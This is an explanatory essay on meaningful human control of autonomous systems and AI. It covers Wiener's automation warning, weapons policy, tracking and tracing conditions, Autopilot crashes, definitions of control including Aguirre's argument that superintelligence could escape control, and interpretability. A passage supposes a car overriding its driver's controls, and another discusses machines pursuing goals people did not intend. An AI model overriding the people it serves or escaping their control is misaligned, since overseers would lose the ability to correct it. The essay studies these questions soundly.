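# Meaningful human control and understandability as requirements for advanced technologies

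## What is human control of a technology, and why must it be "meaningful"?

Meaningful human control is control that shapes what a machine does and leaves people answerable for the result. The word "meaningful" is needed because a person can have the power to stop a machine and still not control it in any useful way. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave the example of a factory owner who programs his plant to make as many bottles as it can. He can switch it off at any time but doesn't know he has a reason to, and by the time he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, a huge stock of unsaleable bottles has bankrupted him.

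The factory owner lacked information, but people can also lack time, as when a driver sees a wall and reaches for the brake too late to avoid hitting it. Because of cases like these, many people now demand that humans keep meaningful control of powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons, and understand them well enough to do so.

### Autonomy and the loop

A machine is autonomous to the extent that it can select and carry out actions without a person approving each one. It doesn't need intelligence or a will. Even a thermostat that turns the heating on and off all night has some autonomy. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) applies "autonomous" to any system that performs tasks with little or no human help, and notes that some fields say "fully automated" instead.

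Autonomy comes in degrees. Most surgical robots have hardly any, since they reproduce the movements of a surgeon who can override them at any moment. Car engineers use a scale that runs from level 0, where the driver does everything, to levels 4 and 5, where the car has full operational control and people at most monitor it from a distance.

A person can be *in the loop* or *on the loop* of such a machine. The loop is the cycle in which the machine takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. Calvert reports close equivalents in writing on weapons. Under "denied autonomy" a person controls every critical event, and under "supervised autonomy" people monitor the weapon at all times and intervene when necessary. He also reports a policy of "boxed autonomy", in which someone sets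 the limits of the weapon's operation beforehand. Boxed autonomy fits neither description very well, because the human decision comes before the loop starts.

A person's place in the loop is therefore a poor guide to how much control they have. Someone who approves every action may know nothing about what they are approving, and an engineer who stopped working on the machine years ago may have determined what it can and cannot do.

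### Control and oversight

Official documents often ask for "human oversight" of AI, including the European Union's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and the AI principles of the OECD, a body of mostly rich countries. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) criticizes such texts for conflating oversight with control and proposes a way to distinguish them.

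On their account, control is meant to prevent failures. It takes place before or while the system runs, through engineering and day-to-day management. Oversight is meant to detect failures, remedy them or give people incentives to avoid them next time. It takes place afterwards or at the level of policy and governance. They draw partly on research on company boards, which describes control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as watching what others do.

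The fuel injector pump in a car engine is controlled without oversight at the moment of action. It works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set its limits beforehand and enforce them automatically. They can do this because they know the pump and the conditions it will meet. A right to appeal to a human official against an automated decision is oversight, because the appeal corrects a decision that has already gone wrong. A system for reporting accidents and near misses is also oversight.

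Some oversight is meant to prevent harm. An alarm may alert an operator to strange readings, or a developer may hire people to attack a system before its release to find its weaknesses (a practice called red-teaming). Manheim and Homewood observe that such prevention ultimately depends on control. The alarm is of little use if the operator cannot act on it, and the weaknesses remain until someone fixes them.

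Manheim and Homewood admit that the boundary between oversight and control is not always sharp. For example, a human inspector at the end of an automated production line may reject faulty goods. The inspector oversees the system if "the system" means only the machines, but is part of how the system controls its output if the term includes the inspector. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to the managers, provided that the managers state what the supervision is for and how it achieves its purpose. In everyday usage, which is looser still, "human oversight" usually covers any watching meant to detect, correct or stop errors, which makes it one means of control among several.

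The distinction exposes a weak form of oversight that goes by the reassuring name "human in the loop". Many organisations give a person the job of approving what a computer has already worked out. Manheim and Homewood describe the result as a "veneer" of human oversight when nobody has built the system to respect that person's judgement. They don't reject the human in the loop altogether, but they ask for deliberate design and an argument that the person really can control the outcome.

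### Understandability and opacity

That argument will usually depend on what the person understands. Understandability is the degree to which a given group of people can grasp how a system works, what it will do and where it fails. The same system can be understandable to one group and not to another. In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, the blogger aelkus retells the story of Jessica, a teenager whose second-hand laptop is controlled by intruders, who record her through its camera, microphone and keyboard without her knowledge. A security engineer might find the intrusion in an afternoon.

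Opacity is the lack of understandability. In Jessica's case, it comes from a lack of expertise. It can also come from secrecy, as when a company refuses to let outsiders examine its software. Or it can come from the nature of the system, when even its makers, with full access to it, cannot follow how it reaches its results.

*Interpretability* is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal computations, while *explainability* is a system's capacity to give people usable reasons for a particular output, whether or not anyone understands its internals. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. If the applicant learns that her debts were too high for her income, she has an explanation she can act on. An interpretability researcher would trace which computations inside the model produced the rejection, and might discover that the debts had little to do with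 it. Manheim and Homewood count both among the tools people need to oversee AI. They compare such tools to a speedometer, which measures speed better than a driver's own senses do.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The worry that people might lose control of machines because they don't understand them is older than today's AI. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made this argument in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. *Science* printed a version in May 1960.

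Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program gives a numerical weight to each of several factors, such as the pieces it has won and their freedom to move, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review its past games, works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and plays on with the new ones. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly beat the people who had programmed them. He concluded that they escaped "completely effective control" by their makers.

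Wiener's claim was mainly about timing. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but this could happen long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. He also argued that people rely on feedback about the effects of their actions to steer, so the power to change a machine's course is of little use without information about when to use it. He compared lacking this information to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand up because they can no longer sense their body's position.

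Speed and obscurity would matter less if machines always pursued what people wanted. Wiener thought they would pursue what people had told them to pursue, like fairy-tale magic that grants a wish to the letter. He imagined a military program that learned its strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the program might sacrifice national survival to win on points. He wrote that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire, but he offered no method for making sure.

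Newspapers took up Wiener's warning. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts how they cast him as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had predicted that machines would come to dominate people. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a celebrated checkers program that learned, replied in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces passages in which he insisted that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by the programmer's rules.

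Wiener had already attacked this idea, stated in almost the same words, as a popular error in his article. Neither man persuaded the other. In comments drafted long after Wiener died in 1964, Samuel (1981) still described Wiener's later views as an "almost paranoid obsession". Samuel acknowledged that computers had by then grown far more powerful than Wiener had foreseen in the early 1950s, but he thought the fears had proved largely unjustified and that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings.

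Samuel and Wiener were partly addressing different questions. Samuel was talking about where a machine's aims come from, while Wiener was talking about whether people can find out in time that those aims are the wrong ones. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do, as Samuel says, and the owner is still ruined. Samuel's view does rightly place the blame on the owner rather than the factory.

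How well the reply applies to present-day AI depends on how developers build it. Most current systems are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them. Developers start with random weights. The training program feeds the network an example, such as the opening words of a sentence, and compares the output with the right answer, in this case the next word. A formula called the loss function, L, turns the error into a single number. The program then moves each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the error, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as w grows. It repeats this over a vast number of examples, and later rounds of training may reward the answers that human raters or automatic checks prefer. Developers work this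 way because nobody knows how to write adequate rules for recognising a face or continuing a conversation, but examples of both are plentiful. They choose the layout of the network, the examples, the measure of error and the length of the training, but they do not write the weights, which are not a list of rules that a person could read and correct.

In the checkers program, people supplied the factors and the machine only adjusted their relative importance, whereas in a neural network the factors also emerge from training. One can still say, as Samuel did, that everything in the finished model derives from something people put in, namely the data and the training procedure, but those people may not know what they have put in.

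### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through a campaign about weapons. In 2012 Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. The British government had promised parliament that the operation of its weapons would always remain under human control. The campaigners welcomed the promise and asked what it meant. The group's director, Thomas Nash, said in International Business Times' *Rage Against The Machines* that unless the government explained this, Britain risked "sleepwalking" into accepting such weapons.

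Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper on British policy, proposed that international law require meaningful human control over *individual attacks*. The group published it on 23 April 2013, the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, began its work in London, according to Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

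That November, diplomats met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gave them an example of human control that is not meaningful. A soldier presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, and has no other information. The soldier is in the loop, since no shot is fired without a human act, but the light determines when the weapon fires. In one respect the soldier is worse off than Wiener's factory owner, who could have inspected his warehouse.

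The phrase spread quickly and became less precise. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, points out that people began to drop the words "over individual attacks". It then became unclear whether they wanted control over each attack, over a weapon's critical functions or over weapon systems in general. These requirements are quite different, since a commander might control where and when the army uses a weapon but have no say in which target it strikes.

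Critics have complained of this vagueness ever since, and Calvert, who favours the concept, concedes that it still gives engineers too little guidance. Article 36 (2016) replied that it had always meant the phrase to structure a debate rather than settle one. A vague phrase can do that, but a law or an engineering specification needs a more precise definition. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the most influential attempt to supply one. They proposed two conditions, "tracking", roughly that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and "tracing", that its actions lead back to a person who understands it and their own responsibility for it.

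## What conditions make control meaningful?

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws the conditions of tracking and tracing from a debate about when it is fair to hold people responsible for what they did. It starts from that debate because people who demand control over weapons also want someone to be held responsible for what the weapons do.

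Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on *compatibilism*, the view that a person can be responsible for an action that has ordinary causes, provided that the person had rational control over it. They do so because this view allows a computer to be one of the causes. Some other philosophers hold that people are responsible for their actions only if they have a special power to escape the influence of their genes, brains and circumstances. On that view, handing a decision to a machine would always remove responsibility for it, since a machine has no such power.

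### Guidance control

In an influential compatibilist theory published in 1998, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. Whether they have it depends on the mechanism, or process, that led them to act.

The mechanism that leads to a person's action must respond to reasons. In a fairly wide range of circumstances, the person would recognise a strong reason to do something else and act on it. A man with agoraphobia who sees someone in the street who needs help may know that he ought to go out, but his phobia makes it extremely hard. Potent drugs and addictions can also prevent people from acting on reasons. What the person would do in other circumstances matters only because it shows what the actual mechanism is like, much as we call a glass fragile because it would break if it fell.

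The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make it their own when they see, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. A victim of brainwashing doesn't meet this condition, because even if they respond to reasons perfectly well, the reasons are someone else's.

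Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this theory to a larger mechanism. When a commander launches an autonomous weapon, the mechanism behind the attack includes the commander's mind, the weapon, and its designers' work. They therefore argue that the whole arrangement of people, devices and rules must respond to reasons and belong to someone. They call the first requirement tracking and the second tracing, and present both as necessary for meaningful human control.

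### Tracking

A system satisfies the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between the person and the final effect. Its makers must also be able to demonstrate this responsiveness.

The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final. You leave to make coffee, and when you return you see Federer serving at match point, so you switch off the TV and conclude that he is the champion. In fact, rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final between the same two players. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know that he had won, since you would have believed the same if he had lost.

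Nozick therefore required a belief to follow the facts in both directions. Let P be a fact, B(P) the belief in it, and □→ the phrase "if the first were so, the second would be so". Then tracking requires:

P □→ B(P), and not-P □→ not-B(P).

A drone's sensors track whether children are present at a target if the sensors would report children when any were there and would not report them otherwise.

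A system can get every answer right and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It made no mistakes, but most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. The program had learned to look for snow, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

Meaningful control requires a system to track people's reasons as well as the facts. If children at the target give the commander a reason to call off the attack, the weapon must detect them and hold its fire.

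A system that works with probabilities can still be under meaningful control if it is reliable enough for its purpose, and people have to decide how reliable is reliable enough. A robot in a hospital, for example, should arguably respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. Engineers can also change the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself.

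The reasons don't have to be good ones, either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control, because it does what she wants and she is clearly guilty. So this kind of control lets us identify who is to blame for a crime without preventing it.

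### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Without this condition, a system that responds very well to reasons could count as being under meaningful human control even if nobody behind it understood it or felt responsible for it.

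Philosophers already used the idea of tracing for cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. If someone secretly drugged his tea, responsibility traces back to that person instead.

Responsibility for what a complex machine does can extend well beyond its operator. Modern airliners have systems that swerve to avoid a collision, and in a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots have a duty to check in advance whether the equipment will let them do what they ought to do. But no pilot can inspect everything, so pilots must rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. The designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible. If they neglect this duty and the pilot is not at fault, they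 may be responsible for an accident.

The same person must understand both what a technology can do and that they are responsible for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the military will answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but have had too little training and overestimate what the weapon can do. If it then kills civilians by mistake, there is a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no one can fairly be blamed because no one had enough control or knowledge.

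Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that if a government tried to close the gap by declaring the commander responsible, this might be unfair, and also hard to enforce because criminal courts usually require knowledge and intention. They see tracing mainly as a way to ensure that someone has the ability and the motive to prevent the harm, though it can also help find a culprit.

### The soldier and the engineer

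The two conditions explain what is wrong with the soldier in Article 36's example, who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. The light might come on even if there were children at the target, and he would still press the button, so the shots do not track his reasons. Even if his officers tell him that he is responsible, tracing does not lead to him, because he is in no position to understand what the weapon is doing.

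Now suppose that, years earlier, an engineer designed the light to come on only when a missile is heading for the ship. She tested it against airliners and fishing boats and specified when nobody should use it. She knows she will have to explain herself if the weapon fires at anything else. The shots respond to her reasons and can be traced back to her understanding. She therefore helps to satisfy both conditions from a distance, while the soldier next to the button contributes almost nothing.

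This conclusion is controversial in the debate about weapons. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and critic of autonomous weapons, insists that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thinks that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control a weapon from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that current procedures are enough. Before deploying such a weapon, a general would have to judge its accuracy and explosive power, whether it could obey the law in that particular place, how much supervision it needed, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could hack it, and how well its operators were trained. A general could be officially required to consider all this and still be unable to do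 it.

They concluded in 2018 that no robot of the time would be under meaningful human control if it could start attacks without supervision in an unpredictable environment. They left open whether future weapons could be under such control.

### A car that hands over to its driver

In 2016 a driver died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a large white lorry. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the system had mistaken the lorry for a piece of the sky. Autopilot could steer and brake on a motorway but required the driver to keep watching and take over when necessary. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later used cars of this type to work out in more detail what a system ought to track.

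A single action usually has several reasons. A woman steers right because she intends to leave the motorway, and she intends to leave it because she plans to go home, perhaps early so that she will do her job well the next day. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes how Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order such reasons on a scale of proximity. *Proximal* reasons are the immediate intentions to steer, brake or accelerate. More *distal* reasons range from plans, such as getting home safely, to the laws, norms and general values of a society. Distal reasons are usually more complex and further in time from the action, and many belong to people outside the car, such as legislators.

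The car in the accident tracked the driver's proximal reasons well, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it twice failed to track his plan to arrive alive. First, it did not recognise that he was in no state to take over, so it did not slow down and stop at the side of the road. Then, just before the crash, it did not detect the lorry.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that a car can be under more meaningful human control when its driver does less of the driving. For example, a more automated car that noticed its driver was inattentive and stopped would be under more meaningful control because it would respond better to what he wanted.

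The car also did badly on tracing. The manufacturer knew the limits of the system but left the driver to answer for accidents. The driver may have known that he was responsible, but he may also have overestimated both the car and his own ability to take over in time. The name "Autopilot" probably made this more likely. If nobody both understood the car's limits and accepted responsibility, this was a responsibility gap of the same type as the one between the programmers and the commanders.

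Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose a simple rule for such a car as an illustration. It should act on the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In one of their stories, Lucy distrusts automation and drives herself home through fog. The car lets her, until it detects a wreck in her lane that she hasn't seen and steers around it. Her plan to get home safely takes priority over her intention to drive straight on.

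The same rule produces a more disturbing result in the case of John, who reaches the wreck in self-driving mode. He knows he has a duty to help, but he is tired and tries to accelerate away. The car disconnects the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. John has lost control in the ordinary sense, but the system is responding to the legislators who made rescue a duty. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not campaigning for such cars. A different rule could give the driver's freedom more weight.

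### Whose reasons count?

The theory requires only that the reasons be human and relevant, so it leaves open whether John or the legislators should win. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral choice on which people may disagree.

In 2022 the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp pointed out that the word "reason" is ambiguous. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, while a *motivating* reason is whatever moves a person to act. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes that it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Writers on tracking usually discuss plans and intentions, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that they should discuss normative reasons instead, because the theory of guidance control concerns those. Addicts, for example, have strong motivating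 reasons to take a drug, but they lack control because they can't act on their normative reasons to stop.

If he is right, tracking may no longer help to identify who is responsible. Some defenders of the theory had hoped to find out who was in control, and therefore responsible, by asking whose reasons the system tracked. Utilitarians, among others, hold that normative reasons are *agent-neutral*, so that a reason for one person is a reason for everybody. If braking would save a life, the driver, the designer and the legislator all have a reason to want the car to brake. A car that responds to this reason isn't responding to any one of them in particular.

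Veluwenkamp sees three options for defenders. They could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but then their theory would contradict a large part of moral philosophy. They could choose motivating reasons, but then they could no longer rely on the theory of guidance control for support. Or they could use tracking only to judge the system's behaviour and use tracing to determine who is responsible. He finds the third option the most plausible. It also seems to require the least change to the theory, since the tracing condition already involves identifying a particular person.

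Kozlovski replies that tracking only normative reasons would sometimes be wrong. A car should presumably refuse if its passenger wants to drive over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. But if a gambling addict wants to go to a casino to bet his child's college fund, many people would say that the car should not decide where he goes, even though his reasons are terrible. Kozlovski discusses a proposal by Siebert and colleagues that could help. Designers would set moral boundaries for the system in advance, and these could keep the car off flower beds while excluding the passenger's choice of destination from its calculations.

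The case of the commander's unlawful attack shows why the choice between the two kinds of reason matters in practice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say her weapon passes the tracking test because it serves her purposes. If only normative reasons count, it fails because it does not respond to the good reasons behind the laws of war. A regulator would have to decide which kind of reason counts before applying the test.

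### When reasons do not settle the choice

Even if everyone agreed on which reasons count, those reasons might not determine a single best action. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination". He takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but it would also be odd to call them exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and for most people it wouldn't.

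This is a problem for tracking because a machine must do something. Giving each reason a value on the proximity scale could let the machine compare them, but Kozlovski objects that this would require a common unit of measurement, which may not exist. For example, an officer may have to respond to a mutiny by soldiers with unpaid wages and poor conditions. Justice, deterrence and reconciliation favour different responses. A program could assign a number to each and calculate the "best" punishment, but the precision would be invented.

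Tracing also becomes harder, at least where a person has to answer for a machine's recommendation. Suppose a hospital's system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, and cites A's age. A's age is a reason to choose A, but there were also reasons to choose B, and neither set of reasons outweighed the other. The doctor can't justify the decision unless she also knows how the designers made the system choose in such cases. She may also be less inclined to challenge the recommendation when several options are reasonable.

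Kozlovski mentions several possible remedies. Designers could make a vague standard more precise by choosing one acceptable interpretation of it. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people can create a new reason to choose one of the options by committing themselves to it. Others suggest that the system should make no recommendation in such cases, though it might then be of little use if such cases are common. Kozlovski leaves developing a solution to future research.

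The objection seems much more serious for some systems than for others. It seems to matter little in the Tesla crash, because the car clearly should have avoided the lorry. But difficult trade-offs are a large part of the work in a hospital or a court, so the objection gives designers of systems used there a reason to leave the final choice to a person, or at least to tell that person which trade-offs are built into the system.

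### Is the concept too vague?

The two conditions have not ended complaints that meaningful human control is vague. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the term has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. They describe meaningful human control as more of a "control philosophy" than a specific, actionable theory.

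Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that whether a system is under control depends on which reasons are relevant, whose they are and how much responsiveness is enough, and that the answers change with the context. The tracing condition is just as flexible. Kozlovski observes that the theory is deliberately vague about whether "understanding" a system means knowing how it typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic, so that people can adapt the theory to different technologies.

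The theory can still guide design, as the example of the automated car shows. It implies that engineers should make the car check whether the driver is able to take over, and stop safely if not. It also implies that road planners might separate automated cars from cyclists, and that licensing authorities should teach drivers what the car cannot do. A designer who asked only whether a human was behind the wheel would have missed these measures.

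The theory does not set thresholds, such as how many seconds of warning the driver must get or how often the car may fail to detect a lorry. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer to treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can satisfy to different degrees. This is useful for comparing two designs, but a regulator who has to approve or reject a car still needs a number from elsewhere.

### Control as getting what you want

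*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set goals and reliably achieve them. The definition does not mention morality or blame. The goals must be plausibly attainable, which excludes travelling faster than light, and success must not be a matter of luck, which excludes winning the lottery. The outcome also cannot be inevitable, so people who want the sun to rise tomorrow do not control the sunrise.

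Chin and colleagues distinguish the *entity* that sets the goals, which may be a person, a company or a country, from the *system* it uses to achieve them. They identify four aspects of control. In an office with heating and cooling, for example, the manager must first be able to set a goal, such as 20°C give or take two degrees, and change it later. Second, there must be a working control loop, in which a thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heating or cooling on or off as needed. Third, the equipment must be powerful enough to cope with the weather, an example of what cyberneticists call requisite variety. Fourth, the goals of the different parts must be aligned so that the parts don't work against each other. This is harder when the parts have goals of their own. A delivery company can deliver parcels on time only if its drivers also want to reach the right addresses on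 schedule.

This definition shifts attention from the machine to what people are trying to do. Chin and colleagues point out that a farmer with a great harvest will still go hungry if he can't cook. People might also control the things they care about, such as their food supply, without directly controlling an AI system. And they can lose control of those things even if no machine gains power over them. For example, judges might be unable to do their work if AI-generated evidence overwhelmed the courts.

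Whether control is meaningful depends on who is supposed to have it and over what. For example, a company may control its deliveries while one of its drivers has lost control of his working day.

### Control as five powers over a machine

In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre considers a more extreme case, superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks. He says that for human control to be meaningful, people must be able to understand the system (comprehensibility), change its goals (goal modification), limit what it may do (behavioural boundaries), overrule its decisions (decision override) and turn it off (emergency shutdown). He argues that people could not secure this level of control over a superintelligence.

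The list is much more concrete than the other two definitions, and an inspector could check it item by item. But it covers only what people can do to a machine, and Wiener's factory owner also had an emergency shutdown. It leaves out whether anyone will use these powers in time or answer for the result. In fairness to Aguirre, those questions would hardly matter for a superintelligence that had no off switch.

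### Three verdicts on one car

A machine can meet two of the three definitions and fail the third. The car that hands over to its driver has Aguirre's five properties if its engineers can explain how it works. The driver can change the destination, the software confines the car to motorways, and he can overrule the software with the steering wheel or turn it off. The car also meets the definition of Chin and colleagues if the driver's goal is to get home, the car takes him there on all but one of many thousands of evenings, and he considers this reliable enough. But it is not under meaningful human control as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, because it keeps going when he falls asleep and nobody both understands its limits and accepts responsibility for them.

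Suppose the manufacturer redesigns the car so that it stops at the roadside when the driver doesn't respond. The engineers have studied how it fails and accept responsibility for it. This car does much better on tracking and tracing, and the driver still gets home, though sometimes late. However, it now lacks one of Aguirre's five properties, because no human can override its decision to stop until it has stopped.

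Finally, suppose the driver takes the redesigned car to a region with heavy snow, where its sensors can't see far enough and it stops every few hundred metres. The car still responds to the human reasons its designers put first, safety and the law, and the engineers are still accountable for it. But the driver can no longer rely on it to get him home, so by Chin and colleagues' definition he has lost control of his journey.

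A law that required only "human control" of cars could therefore permit or forbid each of these versions, depending on which definition the courts adopted. If the law is meant to ensure that someone answers for accidents, tracking and tracing are the best test, since neither of the other definitions mentions responsibility. Aguirre's list is a better guide if the main fear is a machine nobody can stop.

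## How much must people understand what they control?

People who demand control of advanced technologies usually demand that someone understand them too. The argument that connects the two demands can be put in four steps:

1. People control a system only if they can predict what it will do and correct it when it goes wrong.
2. They can predict it only if they understand it.
3. They can correct it only if they understand it.
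4. So they do not control what they do not understand.

Wiener warned about machines that outpace their makers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this warning to AI in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They write that if people are to keep control over whether to deploy an AI system or turn it off, whoever decides must understand its risks and benefits.

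The first premise is too strong if it requires people to predict everything. The owner of a thermostat can't say when the heating will come on tonight, but she knows the room will stay at about 20°C. How much people need to predict also depends on how easily they can correct mistakes. If a spam filter hides a legitimate email, the user can retrieve it from the spam folder, so it hardly matters that nobody predicted the mistake. Nobody can call back a bullet, so the person who fires it needs to know where it will go.

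Aspirin is a counterexample to the second premise. Doctors prescribed it as a painkiller for decades without knowing how it worked, and they predicted its effects well enough. The third premise fails in a similar way, since people can shut off a machine they don't understand, as long as they know that something is wrong and how to shut it off.

The argument therefore depends on what "understand" means. If it means knowing the mechanism, the second and third premises are false. If it means knowing how the system behaves and when not to rely on it, both premises are plausible, but the conclusion no longer rules out machines whose inner workings nobody can follow.

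### Who needs to understand what?

The tracing condition requires one person in the chain to understand what a system can do. In practice several people need to understand different things about it, namely its behaviour, its mechanism and the limits within which it is safe to use.

The developers of a program that examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease need to understand its mechanism well enough to repair it, and to know what was in the pictures it learned from. The nurse who operates it does not need this knowledge, but she must know the program's limits, for example that it works only with a certain camera and only on adults. A regulator needs evidence of how the program behaves, such as how many cases it misses, and enough expertise to judge whether the tests were fair. The patient needs a reason for her result that she can question, and a way to get a second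 examination.

Requiring all four to understand everything would be wasteful. But the developers' understanding is not enough to keep the program under control if nobody has told the nurse about the camera.

### Kinds of opacity

The standard definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, by the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009). A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to trust the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. Some simulations of many interacting individuals produce patterns that nobody could have found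 without running the program.

This definition rightly makes opacity relative to a person and a time. But it is very strict, because a process counts as opaque to anyone who doesn't know even one relevant element of it. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. A scale like this is more useful for choosing between two systems, since both will probably be opaque to some extent.

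Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks* examines programs that classify and rank people or their messages, such as spam filters and credit scores. It distinguishes opacity due to secrecy, to lack of expertise, and to the nature and scale of machine learning itself. Each calls for a different remedy. A court can order a company to disclose its model, and a course can teach an official to read code, but neither will help much if the model consists of billions of numbers that even its developers can't interpret.

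*Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) argues that most accounts of opacity still put too much weight on people's limitations, and that some of the opacity of simulations and machine learning doesn't arise from those limitations. If this is right, better training for the people in charge would not remove this opacity.

### Readable models or tested ones?

One response is to avoid "black box" models, whose workings people cannot follow, where the stakes are high. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) considers two ways to deal with such a model. People can keep it and use another method to explain its outputs, or they can replace it with a model they can read directly, such as a scorecard that adds set numbers of points for a patient's age and high blood pressure. Rudin, a computer scientist, favors replacing black boxes in fields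 like medicine and criminal justice. She warns that explaining them instead is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm.

Post hoc explanations call for caution partly because they usually only approximate the model, so they may be wrong about the case in which someone relies on them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can help doctors understand how a system works and make doctors and the system more accurate together.

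Rudin has also proposed a rule, which she and her colleagues restate in their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021): nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. They expect few black boxes, if any, to qualify.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that demands for interpretability can harm patients. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and it is still unclear why it works. An experienced doctor's judgement is often just as hard to inspect. Medicine has also made serious mistakes by relying on convincing theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

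London would treat a medical AI system much like a drug. Regulators would permit it only for the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, developers would compare it with existing care in trials, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards. If hospitals use a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, some patients will go undiagnosed, so he called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

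Rudin and London disagree less than they seem to. Rudin's rule allows a black box that is clearly more accurate than any readable model, and London objects to readable models mainly when they are less accurate. They disagree about how often one has to choose between accuracy and readability, and about who must prove that the choice is necessary. Researchers can investigate the first question case by case.

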